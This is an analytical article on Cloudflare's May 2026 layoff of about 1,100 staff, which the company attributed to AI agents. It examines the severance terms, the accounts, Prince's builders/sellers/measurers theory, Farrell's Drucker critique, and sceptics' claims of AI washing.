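# Cloudflare's May 2026 job cuts and the role of AI

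## What Cloudflare announced on 7 May 2026

On 7 May 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure and security company based in San Francisco, announced that it would cut more than 1,100 jobs, about a fifth of its staff. It was the company's first mass layoff. The same afternoon, Cloudflare reported that its revenue had grown 34% in a year. Its founders said that AI agents had changed which jobs the company needed, and that the cuts were not meant to save money. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using software tools, with little human direction. Given a bug report, for example, an agent might search the code, write a fix and run the tests.

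Other technology companies were also cutting jobs. Two days before Cloudflare's announcement, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it would cut roughly 700 jobs, according to the Miami Herald's *California tech company Cloudflare to lay off more than 1,000 workers*. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 85,411 job cuts at US technology employers from January to April, a third more than in the same months of 2025. Rooprai and Dey reported for Reuters that the payments firm Block had said in February it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, in a similar reorganisation around AI.

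### What Cloudflare does

Cloudflare runs a network of servers in more than 330 cities. Website owners route their traffic through it, and the servers block attacks and deliver pages from a location close to the visitor so that they load faster. The company also sells protection for businesses' internal networks and lets software developers run their own programs on its servers, mainly through a product called Workers. Most of its revenue comes from subscriptions. Cloudflare's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, divides customers into contracted ones, who typically sign up for one to three years, pay-as-you-go ones, who subscribe through the website and usually pay by credit card, and free ones. The free customers bring in no revenue, but their traffic lets Cloudflare see new threats early, and some of them later start to pay. Cloudflare had about 332,000 paying customers at the end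 of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, the 4,416 customers that paid more than $100,000 a year supplied 72% of revenue. Cloudflare had revenue of $2.17 billion in 2025 and a net loss of $102.3 million, and it has lost money every year since it was founded.

### The afternoon of 7 May

Cloudflare told its staff first, in an email from its co-founders, Matthew Prince, the chief executive, and Michelle Zatlyn, the president. They also published the text on the company's blog, whose feed gives the time as 20:15 GMT (Cloudflare, 2026). That was 1:15 pm in San Francisco, 15 minutes after the New York Stock Exchange had closed and 45 minutes before a call with investors. It was 9:15 pm at Cloudflare's offices in London and Lisbon, and 4:15 am the next day at its office in Singapore. Nearly half of the company's employees worked outside the United States.

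Employees could not tell from this email whether they were losing their jobs. Prince and Zatlyn promised in *Building for the future* to send every employee a second message "within the next hour", using both work and personal addresses for those who were leaving. The founders had decided against letting managers pass on the news bit by bit. They wrote that Prince had personally sent every offer letter in the company's history, and that it did not feel right for this message to come from anyone else. If the first email went out only a few minutes before the blog post, the hour ended at about the time the investor call began.

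Prince and Zatlyn said they were making one large cut because a series of smaller ones, or a reorganisation over several quarters, would have kept employees anxious for longer and slowed the company's work. "We don't want to do it again for the foreseeable future," they wrote, though they did not rule out further cuts. They said they would talk to staff live about the cuts at an all-hands meeting, but the email gave no date for it.

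Cloudflare also filed a Form 8-K dated the same day. US-listed companies file this report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, when something important to investors happens between their regular reports. Cloudflare's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes the cut as part of a plan to speed up the company's move to an "agentic AI-first operating model", its name for organising its work around AI agents. The filing gives a percentage ("approximately 20%"), a cost estimate and a timetable, but its main text doesn't give the number of jobs. The attached results release (Cloudflare, 2026) gives the number as "approximately 1,100 people", where the founders had written "more than 1,100". The filing also warns that the benefits Cloudflare expected from AI tools might not arrive, but companies routinely attach such warnings to their forecasts, so this is weak evidence of any real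 doubt.

The investor call started at 2 pm Pacific time. According to the transcript, Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Prince began with the quarter's results and a series of new customer contracts before turning to the layoff. Thomas Seifert, the chief financial officer, then gave the percentage and the cost, and said that the cuts fell across all functions and regions. The first analyst to speak, Matthew Hedberg of RBC Capital Markets, asked why the company was making the cuts now, when its results were so strong. Prince returned to the layoff at the end of the call, telling investors, "We've never done something like this in Cloudflare's history."

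By that evening, Cloudflare had not given an exact number of job losses or a breakdown by country. The Miami Herald noted that the company also did not say how many of the cuts would be in its San Francisco office.

### The severance terms

Prince and Zatlyn wrote that the severance packages "lead the industry", though they offered no comparison with other companies. The email contained four terms:

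- Departing employees would receive the equivalent of their full base pay to the end of 2026. From 7 May that is 34 weeks, or nearly eight months.
- In the United States, Cloudflare would continue its support for health coverage until the end of the year. For other countries the founders said only that coverage differs from place to place.
- Shares would go on vesting until 15 August.
- Cloudflare would waive the one-year minimum for vesting.

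Technology companies often pay part of a salary in shares that employees come to own in instalments, a process called vesting. Someone who leaves normally gives up any shares that have not yet vested. Cloudflare continued vesting for departing staff until 15 August, which gave them about three more months of shares than if vesting had stopped on the day of the announcement.

Newer employees stood to lose more under the ordinary rules, because share awards commonly have a "cliff", which means nothing vests until the employee has been at the company for a year. Someone who joined in mid-February 2026 with an award spread evenly over four years would have left with no shares under those rules. With the cliff waived and the award pro-rated to August, they would keep six months' worth, or an eighth of the total.

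Everyone's severance pay ran to the same date, so on the terms in the email a recent recruit would get as many months as someone who had worked there for ten years. Many employers instead tie severance to length of service. Cloudflare promised base pay, which does not normally include bonuses or sales commission. For a salesperson who earned much of their income from commission, 34 weeks of base pay would be worth much less than 34 weeks of normal earnings.

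### The expected cost and the timetable

Cloudflare estimated in the filing that the plan would cost between $140 million and $150 million in restructuring charges, the one-off costs of a reorganisation. Between $105 million and $110 million of this would be cash for notice periods, severance payments, benefits and related costs. The other $35 million to $40 million was the cost of the vesting shares, which the company has to record as an expense although it pays no cash for them.

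The cash part of the charge averages between $95,000 and $100,000 for each of the 1,100 people, and the whole charge averages roughly $130,000. Any one person may have received much more or less, because the workforce was spread across many countries and pay levels.

Cloudflare could easily cover the cost of the job cuts. It held $4.16 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, and Seifert told investors that the company had not changed its 2026 forecast for free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment).

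The company expected most of the charge to fall in the second quarter, from April to June, and the plan to be substantially complete by the end of September. Cloudflare did not explain why the plan would take months when everyone was to learn within an hour whether they were losing their jobs, but the likely reason is employment law outside the United States. The cost estimate includes notice periods, and some of the company's foreign staff have works councils, elected employee bodies that employers in several European countries must consult before large layoffs.

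The estimate was slightly low. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare shares jump 18% on revenue beat and raised full-year outlook* (2026) put restructuring and other charges at $150.7 million for the second quarter alone.

### Why the percentages differ

Most news reports gave the size of the cut as 20%, but the headcount in the same article may imply 21%. Reuters and the Miami Herald, for example, both took the 20% from Cloudflare's announcement but gave a headcount of 5,156, which is the annual report's figure for full-time employees at the end of 2025. The 1,100 jobs cut are 21.3% of that number.

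The company's own figure of 20% fits a later headcount. On the call, Seifert said Cloudflare had approximately 5,500 employees at the end of March 2026, and 1,100 is 20% of that. The company had added around 340 people in the first three months of the year.

The March count is the better base because it is closer to the day of the cut, but Seifert gave a round number and did not say whether it covered only full-time employees, as the December figure does. The figure for job losses, "more than 1,100", is also imprecise. On a base of 5,500, every 55 job losses above 1,100 would add one percentage point, so the true share could be a little above 20%.

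### How to read the company's results

Much of the later argument about the layoff depends on Cloudflare's accounts, which the company reports in two versions. GAAP results use generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules that every listed company must follow. Non-GAAP results are the company's own adjusted version, which leaves out items such as share-based pay and restructuring charges. Companies argue that the adjusted numbers better reflect the underlying business. Critics usually object that share-based pay is a real cost, since employees receive it for their work and it dilutes other shareholders' holdings.

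For Cloudflare the choice of version decides whether the company made a profit. These are the figures from its release for the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $639.8 million:

| | GAAP | Non-GAAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross profit | $455.6 million | $465.7 million |
| Gross margin | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| Operating result | loss of $62.0 million | profit of $73.1 million |
| Operating margin | −9.7% | 11.4% |
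| Net result | loss of $22.9 million | profit of $94.0 million |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, such as running the network. Under GAAP, Cloudflare spent $184.2 million of its $639.8 million in revenue on these costs, for a gross margin of 71.2%. Operating margin is the share left after all operating costs, including the pay of salespeople, engineers and administrators, but before interest and tax. By this measure, Cloudflare lost almost 10 cents per dollar of revenue under GAAP and earned about 11 cents on the adjusted basis.

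According to the transcript of the call, Seifert told investors that the non-GAAP gross margin had fallen by 130 basis points (1.3 percentage points) in a year. But the release shows a fall of 4.3 points, from 77.1% to 72.8%, and its profit and revenue figures confirm this. Seifert or the transcriber probably meant 430 basis points.

The GAAP result includes the full restructuring charge for the layoff, while the adjusted result leaves it out. The savings on salaries, once they start, improve both results. A reader who looked only at the adjusted figures for the following quarters would therefore see the savings from the layoff but not the cost of carrying it out.

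The same goes for the forecasts, or guidance, that Cloudflare published that day, which gave profit only on the non-GAAP basis. For the second quarter, it expected revenue of $664 million to $665 million and an adjusted operating profit of $90 million to $91 million, a margin of nearly 14%. For all of 2026, it expected revenue of $2.805 billion to $2.813 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $418 million to $421 million, or about 15%. Both revenue forecasts implied growth of about 30% on the year before, down from 34% in the first quarter. First-quarter revenue and earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts, but the shares fell by more than 20%, as SecurityWeek's *Cloudflare Lays Off 1,100 Employees in AI-Driven Restructuring* reported the following week.

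## Cloudflare's case: AI changed which jobs it needs

On the day of the layoff, Cloudflare's leaders argued that AI had made some employees so productive that the company needed fewer people to support them. Two weeks later, on 20 May, the Wall Street Journal published *How I Choose Which Cloudflare Employees to Replace With AI* (Prince, 2026), which proposes a theory about which jobs AI will replace at any company. Most of the later argument about the layoff refers to this article.

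### From the turning point to the layoff

Prince told investors that Cloudflare had spent four years selling services to companies that build with AI, but had wanted evidence of a return before investing heavily in AI for its own staff. He put the turning point in November 2025, according to the call transcript. From then on, he said, some team members were "2, 10, even 100 times more productive" than before, and he compared the change to swapping a manual screwdriver for an electric one. The company's use of AI rose by more than 600% in the three months before the layoff.

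Prince did not explain how Cloudflare had measured these gains. He said that new code, fixed bugs and completed backlog work had all risen by record amounts in the first quarter, but he gave no figures. A hundredfold gain is believable for a single task, such as writing a script that once took two weeks, but much harder to believe for a whole job. If AI speeds up only half of someone's work, even an infinitely fast tool can at most double their output.

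Prince said the big improvements had come among people who write code or talk directly to customers, and that companies would depend less on the staff who support them. Seifert explained that in sales, Cloudflare planned to have fewer support staff for each account executive (a salesperson with a personal sales target) and to spend the savings on more account executives. Suppose the two roles cost the same, and each account executive needs one support worker. A budget for 30 people then pays for 15 account executives. If AI lets one support worker serve two of them, the same budget pays for 20. Cloudflare had already started to shift in this direction, since most of its first-quarter hires went into sales.

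This example clarifies the founders' statement that the layoff was "not a cost-cutting exercise," since the company would spend the money on other jobs instead of saving it. The statement is true only to the extent that Cloudflare does so. Seifert also told investors that efficiency would grow faster than revenue, and the company forecast an adjusted operating margin of about 15% for 2026, up from 11% in the first quarter. Cloudflare seems to have planned to keep at least part of the savings as profit.

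Adam Borg, an analyst at Stifel, asked on the call about the rising cost of AI tools, and apparently also how much of the layoff was meant to offset it. Prince said costs had risen, but by less than at other companies, because Cloudflare runs many AI models on its own servers and sends simple tasks to cheaper ones. He didn't say whether the job cuts would help pay for the increase.

Prince and Zatlyn made one large cut in May partly because they wanted to avoid the anxiety and delay of repeated cuts. They also argued that Cloudflare had overtaken older companies held back by outdated systems and processes, and that now, as the leader, it could not rely on its own old ways of working. On the call, Prince said that roles were changing so dramatically that the company had to do something dramatic in response. "Just because you're fit doesn't mean you can't get fitter," he told Hedberg, who had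 asked about the timing.

The founders wrote, "We've asked the team to do this only once." I can see why a company would want that, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of the argument.

According to Prince, within six months AI had changed which jobs Cloudflare needed. If the tools keep improving at a similar pace, the company could not have known in May 2026 which jobs it would need in 2027. A single round of cuts can account for later improvements only by eliminating more jobs than current tools justify, which means some people lose their jobs before AI can do their work.

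The founders also did not mention retraining or transfers in their letter, though departing staff might have expected an explanation. They wrote that the decision did not reflect anyone's talent, and Prince later said that Cloudflare had a record number of open positions. An accountant can't quickly become a software engineer, but someone in sales support might well become an account executive.

### Builders, sellers and measurers

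In the Wall Street Journal article, Prince sorted a company's employees into three groups. HR Reporter's *‘Who did I decide to replace with AI?’* gives his definitions: builders create products, sellers sell them, and measurers do everything else. His examples of measurers' work were internal audit, revenue recognition (deciding in which period a sale counts as revenue), finance, legal, compliance, middle management and operations. "The vast majority of those we laid off last week were measurers," he wrote.

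The third group is a leftover category, and its name does not describe everyone in it. Company lawyers who negotiate contracts and operations managers who keep an office running measure very little. The category also differs from the one Prince had used on 7 May, when he talked about people who support coders and salespeople. The explanation for the job losses changed too. On the call, it was that front-line staff had become so productive that they needed less help. In the article, it was that AI could do the measurers' own work better than they could. Both may be true, but testing the first requires data on how much support a salesperson or engineer uses, while testing the second requires comparing AI with the people who used to do the work.

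Cloudflare also cut some builders. Seifert had told investors that the cuts affected nearly every team, with account executives the only real exception. Prince's "vast majority" is consistent with some engineers being among those who left.

The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Prince says builders and sellers are safe* reported that Prince thought sellers were safe because people still control budgets and prefer to buy from other people, who can earn their trust. This is plausible for the large contracts that bring in most of Cloudflare's revenue. It is less convincing for small customers, who already subscribe through the website without meeting a salesperson. On the investor call, Prince described "agentic commerce", in which AI agents deal with businesses on people's behalf, as a source of growth for Cloudflare. If large customers let agents choose their suppliers, his argument could become weaker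 for them too, because an agent has no obvious reason to prefer a human salesperson.

Prince's case against the measurers was that AI systems are "tireless, independent, efficient and available", and can measure a company in more detail and more precisely than even its best employees. His most concrete example was internal audit. HR Reporter wrote that Cloudflare's audit team used to examine a handful of risk areas each quarter, but the company was moving to a system in which AI checks every business risk all the time. Prince also said that Cloudflare was closing its books faster and that he had a better view of performance and talent than ever.

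The argument is strongest on coverage. Human auditors check samples because they don't have time to check everything, and software largely removes that limit. But checking more, or faster, does not make each judgment more accurate. An AI auditor that raises thousands of false alarms could leave the company worse informed than a small team that picks its targets well. It is also doubtful that the software is "independent". Independent auditors normally do not answer to the managers whose work they check, and software that those managers set up and can change is not automatically independent in this sense.

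### The engineer who becomes ten times more productive

Prince's claim that builders are safe contradicts a common view that software engineers are among the workers most exposed to AI. Angelo (2026), in *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*, cited a study by the AI company Anthropic which found that AI could in theory do most of the tasks in finance, legal and management jobs, and most of the tasks of engineers and sales representatives too. So AI's abilities can't explain why Cloudflare should keep one group and cut another.

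Prince argued that if AI makes an engineer ten times as productive, a company should hire as many engineers as it can find. At the same salary, and leaving aside the price of the AI tools, each piece of software would cost a tenth as much to produce. Projects that were once too expensive would become worth doing, so the company would want more software. It would need more engineers, though, only if it wanted more than ten times as much software as before.

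Take a company with 100 engineers. If it wants the same amount of software as before, it now needs only 10 of them. To keep all 100 busy it must want ten times as much, and to justify hiring it must want more than that. Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, a tenfold fall in cost multiplies the demand for software by 10^*e* and the number of engineers by 10^(*e* − 1):

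| Elasticity of demand | Software the company wants | Engineers it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | the same amount | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32 |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 316 |

Prince's conclusion therefore follows only if the elasticity is above 1. That could be true of Cloudflare for some time, since its revenue was growing by a third a year and it had added a million developers to its platform in a single quarter. But a company can use only so much software, because someone has to decide what to build, customers have to want it, and every new product needs maintenance. Prince also told investors that engineers were working through the technical backlog at a record rate, and they could eventually finish it.

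The same reasoning should apply to measurers, but Prince's audit example doesn't fit it well. Cloudflare wanted far more auditing than before, of every risk and all the time, yet it expected to need fewer people. Fixed demand for auditing therefore can't explain why more productive auditors would mean fewer jobs. Prince must have expected AI to do the extra auditing largely on its own, but extra software to keep needing engineers. That is a prediction about how far AI agents can work without supervision, and it could change as the agents improve. Cloudflare's demand for more software would no longer protect engineers' jobs if agents came to build and maintain it with little human help.

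Cloudflare kept recruiting junior builders. According to HR Reporter, it hired 1,111 paid interns for the summer of 2026 from nearly a million applicants, and Prince expected most of them to receive full-time offers. Cloudflare's *One year later* (2026), a blog post from October, counted more than 750 "early-career builders" who had shipped products, across 48 teams, a year after the company announced its goal of 1,111. This lower figure may count something different, since an intern can work at a company without shipping anything. Internships are also temporary, so either figure is weak evidence that Cloudflare needed more permanent engineers.

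### What Drucker wrote

Prince credited his scheme to Peter Drucker, a writer who did much to establish management as a subject of study. He said he had gone back to Drucker's 1954 book *The Practice of Management* to understand how AI would disrupt business.

The political scientist Henry Farrell replied that Prince had badly misread Drucker. In *AI Isn't Management. Try Explaining That to Matthew Prince*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell pointed out that Drucker did not divide staff into builders, sellers and measurers. Drucker regarded measurement as one of five things every manager does, along with setting objectives, organising, motivating and communicating, and developing people.

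Drucker's words mostly support Farrell, though Prince's first two groups, builders and sellers, have a basis in the book. The summary of its fifth chapter gives the purpose of a business as "to create a customer" and names two entrepreneurial functions, marketing and innovation. *Any Organization Has Only Two Functions*, a chapter in the later book *Drucker on Marketing*, attributes to one of Drucker's earliest management books the stronger claim that marketing and innovation produce results and everything else is a cost. A chief executive could easily derive builders from innovation and sellers from marketing.

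Drucker distinguished marketing from selling, and the 1954 summary includes the phrase "Marketing not a specialized activity", meaning that it is not the job of one department. Prince wrote that Cloudflare's marketing team "was teeming with measurers", and the company cut it heavily. Drucker thought marketing was one of the two functions that mattered most, but Prince's scheme, which he credited to Drucker, placed much of the marketing staff outside both.

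Drucker and Prince disagree more deeply about measurement. Drucker wanted managers to have measurements of their own work so that they could direct themselves. The 1954 book, as Farrell quotes it, describes a company whose control section audited every unit and sent the results only to the president. Managers nicknamed the section "the president's Gestapo", and more and more of them ran their units to do well in the audits rather than to perform well. In an extract from his later book *Management*, printed in a Philippine government newspaper, Drucker (1975) listed the same five operations and again warned against using measurement to control people "from the outside and above". Prince wrote that as chief executive he had never had better tools to measure the business, "including identifying our rising stars". This is close to the use of measurement that Drucker opposed.

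Farrell worries that a company that labels its managers as measurers may find out too late that they did other things as well. Managers have to balance goals that have no common unit, such as this quarter's sales and the training of new staff. He argues in the Programmable Mutter essay that AI can take over a good deal of measurement but can't reliably replace this kind of judgment. Drucker had expected automation to require many more managers.

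The layoff could have been the right decision even if Prince misread Drucker, and a forecast from 1954 is poor evidence about AI agents in 2026. Farrell allows that Prince may have written a sloppy article about sound decisions. Drucker also accepted that a company's overhead can include expensive people it needs only because it is badly organised.

The share of a manager's time spent on measuring matters more. Prince wrote that Cloudflare cut middle managers because AI lets each remaining manager look after more people. If managers spend half their time on tracking and reporting, and AI takes over all of it, each could manage twice as many people and give every one of them as much attention as before. If tracking takes up only a fifth of the time, a manager with eight people could take on just two more. With more than ten, each employee would get less of the manager's time for everything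 else, including the judgment that Farrell has in mind.

### No precedent, and a coming norm

Prince claimed that the layoff had no precedent. According to HR Reporter, Cloudflare had not found another US public company that cut more than 20% of its staff while growing at more than 30%. The Decoder reported a stronger version of the claim, that no comparable case exists.

The strong version of Prince's claim is false. Unity, a San Francisco company that makes software for building video games, announced in January 2024 that it would cut about 1,800 jobs, a quarter of its workforce. Its revenue had grown by more than half in 2023. Unity is not a close match for Cloudflare, because most of that growth came from a merger with the advertising software company ironSource in late 2022, while Cloudflare was growing mainly by selling more of its own services. Prince could save the claim by limiting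 it to growth without acquisitions, but it would then cover even fewer companies.

Few companies could count as precedents, because both thresholds are close to Cloudflare's own numbers. A company that grew 28% and cut 25% would not qualify, although its case would be much the same. Cloudflare itself would narrowly miss the growth threshold on its forecast for the whole of 2026, which implied growth of just under 30%. Fast-growing companies normally need more people, so it is unusual for one to cut so many jobs, but we can conclude little else from the lack of an exact match.

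Prince's second claim was a forecast that "what we did" would probably become the norm within a year. The forecast runs until May 2027, more than five months from now. A narrow reading would require most public companies with growth above 30% to cut at least a fifth of their staff. A looser reading would require companies of all kinds to reorganise around AI and cut support and management jobs, which is closer to what Prince had told investors on 7 May.

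The layoffs that journalists compared with Cloudflare's do not support the narrow reading. Block cut a larger share of its staff than Cloudflare, but it did so in February, before Cloudflare's cuts, so it can't have been following Cloudflare. Angelo reported that Meta cut 10% of its workers in the same week that Prince's article appeared. That is half the share Cloudflare cut, and it came too soon to be a response to the article.

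The looser reading has better support. Angelo also cited a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which US employers had linked 49,135 job cuts to AI in 2026 by May, nearly as many as in all of 2025. More employers were clearly giving AI as a reason for layoffs. But the count relies on employers' stated reasons, so it would also rise if companies had only found AI a more acceptable explanation than the ones they used before.

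## The sceptics' case: fast hiring, thinner margins and a convenient explanation

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that a company makes mainly for other reasons. Angelo reported in Fortune in May that some business leaders suspected it in at least part of that year's technology layoffs. The Decoder made the fullest case against Cloudflare, saying the company had hired too many people, was losing money and had shrinking margins. When Fortune asked for comment, Cloudflare pointed to Prince's article and the founders' email and did not answer the charge separately.

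The sceptics could be right even if AI played some part in the cuts. The Decoder allowed that Prince may have counted on real efficiency gains and may have been sincere about why he kept some people and not others. The question is whether Cloudflare would have cut about as many jobs in May 2026 if its AI tools had been no better than a year earlier. Nobody outside the company can know that, but its hiring record and accounts give some idea of how strong the other reasons were.

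### Did Cloudflare hire too many people?

Cloudflare's annual report, filed on 26 February 2026, confirms the headcounts that The Decoder used. The last row of this table shows each year's revenue divided by the number of employees at year-end.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees at year end | 3,682 | 4,263 | 5,156 |
| Growth in employees | | 16% | 21% |
| Revenue | $1,296.7 million | $1,669.6 million | $2,167.9 million |
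| Growth in revenue | | 29% | 30% |
| Revenue per employee | $352,000 | $392,000 | $420,000 |

Cloudflare's staff grew by 40% in two years, and the pace was increasing. By the end of March 2026 the company had about 5,500 employees, roughly 1,240 more than at the start of 2025. Cutting 1,100 jobs undid almost 90% of that increase, which to a sceptic looks like reversing 15 months of hiring.

The timing also supports the sceptics' case. Prince dated the turning point in AI to November 2025, yet Cloudflare added around 340 people in the first quarter of 2026. In December, Cloudflare (2025) still planned to hire 1,111 interns over the following year. Most of the first-quarter hires went into sales, which Prince wanted to expand, so they don't contradict his account. But Cloudflare grew its staff by nearly 7% in one quarter and cut a fifth of its staff in the next, so its management either changed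 its plans quickly or planned badly.

The best reply is that revenue grew by 67% over the same two years, much faster than staff. If Cloudflare had hired in step with revenue, it would have ended 2025 with about 6,160 employees, a thousand more than it had. General and administrative costs, which include departments such as finance and legal, also fell from 11% to 10% of revenue in the year to the first quarter of 2026. One would expect that share to rise if office staff had grown out of control.

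This reply is only partly convincing. A growing software company should get more revenue from each employee anyway, because it does not need a second legal department when its sales double. Cloudflare could have become more efficient overall and still have had too many people in marketing or middle management.

The Decoder also cited a passage in the annual report as an admission that rapid hiring was causing problems. Cloudflare wrote there that its growth "has placed, and future growth will continue to place, a significant strain" on its management and its administrative, operational and financial infrastructure. Fast-growing companies commonly publish such warnings, and this one covers growth in customers, internet traffic and office locations as well as staff. It is also odd evidence of overhiring, because a company whose administrators are under strain probably has too few of them or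 gives them poor systems. The remedies Cloudflare listed included training new employees and improving those systems. Elsewhere in the report, published ten weeks before it announced the layoff, Cloudflare told investors that it would keep hiring.

Prince also told investors he would guess that Cloudflare would have more employees in 2027 than at any point in 2026. It had about 4,400 people after the cut, so it would have to add at least 1,100, or 25%. A company that simply thought it had grown too big would be unlikely to expect that. A company with too many people in the wrong jobs might, but that is close to what Prince said. The disagreement is over whether those jobs were unnecessary from the start or became unnecessary because of AI, and company-wide headcount can't show which.

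### Was Cloudflare short of money?

According to Cloudflare's results release, its GAAP gross margin fell from 75.9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 71.2% a year later. The direct cost of providing its services rose by about 60% while revenue rose by 34%. The margin had already fallen to 73.6% in the last quarter of 2025, from 76.4% a year before, according to Converge Digest. Cloudflare's first-quarter operating loss also grew, from $53.2 million in 2025 to $62.0 million in 2026.

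At the previous year's gross margin, Cloudflare would have earned $30 million more in the first quarter of 2026, or $120 million over a full year. The layoff was large enough to make up for that shortfall. Cloudflare expected to spend $105 million to $110 million in cash on the departing staff, mostly, it seems, on about 34 weeks of base pay. That suggests their base pay totalled roughly $160 million a year, though this is a rough estimate because the cash figure also includes benefits and the cost of notice periods.

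Cloudflare's defenders can point out that its operating loss shrank from 11.1% to 9.7% of revenue. The loss was also not new, because the company had never made an annual profit. With more than $4 billion in cash and securities, it was in no danger of running out of money.

They can also point to free cash flow, which rose from $52.9 million to $84.1 million, but $18.7 million of that $31.2 million increase came from investing less. Investment, mostly in equipment, fell from $92.9 million to $74.2 million, while cash from operations grew only about 9%, from $145.8 million to $158.3 million. The lower investment was unlikely to last. Seifert said on the call that spending on the network had been 9% of revenue in the first quarter but would be 14% to 15% for the whole year.

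### The costs that moved

Cloudflare attributed part of the fall in its gross margin to an accounting effect. The company counts the cost of carrying free users' traffic as marketing, since the free service attracts future customers. When a free user starts to pay, the company instead counts that cost as a direct cost of providing the service. Prince said many free users were developers who had begun to pay for the company's developer tools.

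A company with $100 of revenue and $24 of direct costs has a gross margin of 76%. If it moves $2 of traffic costs from sales and marketing to direct costs, its gross margin drops to 74%, but its total spending and operating profit do not change. In Cloudflare's transcript of the call, Seifert described the effect as "literally a wash".

If this explains the fall, sales and marketing should have shrunk as a share of revenue by about as much as direct costs grew. The following figures are adjusted (non-GAAP) because Seifert gave the marketing figures only in that form. The columns do not add up to exactly 100% because he rounded most of the figures.

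| Share of revenue | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct cost of service | 22.9% | 27.2% |
| Sales and marketing | 38% | 36% |
| Research and development | 16% | 16% |
| General and administrative | 11% | 10% |
| Operating profit | 11.7% | 11.4% |

Direct costs rose by 4.3 percentage points as a share of revenue, while marketing fell by between 1.9 and 2.9 points, allowing for rounding. Even if marketing's entire fall came from traffic costs moving into direct costs, that would explain between just under half and about two-thirds of the fall in gross margin.

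The comparison is only suggestive, because other factors also affected marketing's share. Cloudflare said its salespeople had become more productive, which would lower the share without any cost moving. It was also hiring salespeople at the fastest pace since 2023, which would raise the share and could hide a larger transfer. When Seifert explained the effect, he did not say how many dollars had moved. He also attributed it partly to the developer products, which currently earn a lower gross margin than the rest of the business. Moving traffic costs between categories does not change profit, but a shift towards lower-margin products does, unless those products also cost less to sell, as Seifert said they do.

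The bottom row of the table is the best evidence against a financial emergency. Adjusted operating margin fell only 0.3 points, so Cloudflare had offset nearly all the lost gross margin elsewhere before it cut any jobs.

The company's forecasts give the sceptics a better argument. To reach its profit forecast for 2026, Cloudflare needed an adjusted operating margin of about 16% over the last three quarters of the year, up from 11.4% in the first. Seifert warned that gross margin might keep falling in the near term. Even if it held steady at 72.8%, other running costs would have to drop from about 61% of revenue to 57%. Pay is a large part of those costs at a software company, and a layoff is one of the quickest ways to reduce them.

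Seifert also said that Cloudflare expected its "Rule of 40" score to rise from about 46 to above 50 the next year. Software investors calculate this score by adding a company's growth rate to its profit margin, and they consider 40 a good total. A company growing at 30% would need a 20% margin to score 50.

A planned rise in margins of this size is hard to reconcile with the claim that the layoff wasn't a cost-cutting exercise. It doesn't prove that Cloudflare set the margin targets before it decided on the layoff, because the forecast already included the cuts. Without them, the company could have forecast lower margins.

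### Were the job cuts paying for AI?

Cloudflare might have cut jobs because AI is expensive, whether or not AI could do the work. Adam Borg, the Stifel analyst, raised this on the call, asking in the transcript "how much of this risk is to offset" the cost of AI tools. "Risk" is probably a mishearing of "RIF", short for "reduction in force", or layoff. If so, Borg asked directly whether the job cuts were meant to pay for AI.

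Prince answered only the part about costs. He said Cloudflare runs models on its own servers, sends easy tasks to cheaper models and gets good prices from the big AI developers because most of them are its customers. He gave no total for its AI spending. A 600% increase makes usage seven times what it was, so even if the average cost per use had halved, the bill would be three and a half times as large. Borg's second question was about something else.

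Some of the saving Prince described may only shift the cost to hardware. He said Cloudflare could handle simple tasks on its own equipment "at essentially no marginal cost". This is roughly true of a chip that would otherwise sit idle, but Cloudflare had to buy the chip, and its accounts spread the price over several years as depreciation. If internal AI use keeps growing, the company will eventually need more chips.

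The research firm Morningstar took a similar view of the whole company, saying that Cloudflare was trading salaries for higher infrastructure costs and depreciation to protect its profitability, according to The Decoder. The amounts make this plausible. Cloudflare's forecasts imply network spending of about $400 million in 2026, or 14% to 15% of revenue, which is more than twice the estimated base pay of the people who left.

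Much of that equipment serves customers, though, and Cloudflare would have needed it even if its employees had never used AI agents. You could also describe almost any company that cuts one cost while another rises as trading one for the other. Morningstar's description fits the accounts, but we can't tell from it what Cloudflare's leaders would have done if computing had been cheaper.

Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that whether or not AI is taking over particular jobs, it is taking the money that used to pay for them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). A layoff made to free up money for AI is a borderline case of AI washing. If Cloudflare made its cuts for this reason, AI would be the cause, but the company told its staff that it no longer needed their roles, not that it needed the money for something else.

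### A convenient explanation

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks AI gives companies cover for cuts they should have made anyway. Angelo quoted him as saying on a podcast that "every large company is overstaffed", many of them by 75%, and that they now have "the silver bullet excuse: Ah, it's AI." Andreessen gave no data for the 75% figure in the remarks Angelo quoted, and he was not talking specifically about Cloudflare. His explanation of the motive is still reasonable, because crediting AI makes a chief executive appear ahead of competitors, while blaming overhiring means admitting a mistake.

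Cloudflare had an extra motive to credit AI for the cuts, because it sells the tools that it says made the jobs unnecessary. Prince told investors that its staff work with AI through an internal system called Cloudflare OS, which runs on the company's own developer platform. He said that technology chiefs at other companies who saw a demonstration wanted it too, and that Cloudflare might turn more of its internal tools into products. Saying that these tools transformed a company of 5,500 people is good advertising for them. That is a reason to ask for better evidence, but the account could still be true, since a company that builds such tools would probably benefit from them early.

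Sceptics find Block the most telling comparison. When the payments company cut nearly half its staff in February, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools let smaller teams work in new ways. He later conceded that Block had hired too many people during the Covid pandemic, The Decoder reported. The same article mentions the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor, which cut about 1,300 jobs in the summer of 2025 and also attributed the cuts to AI without offering proof.

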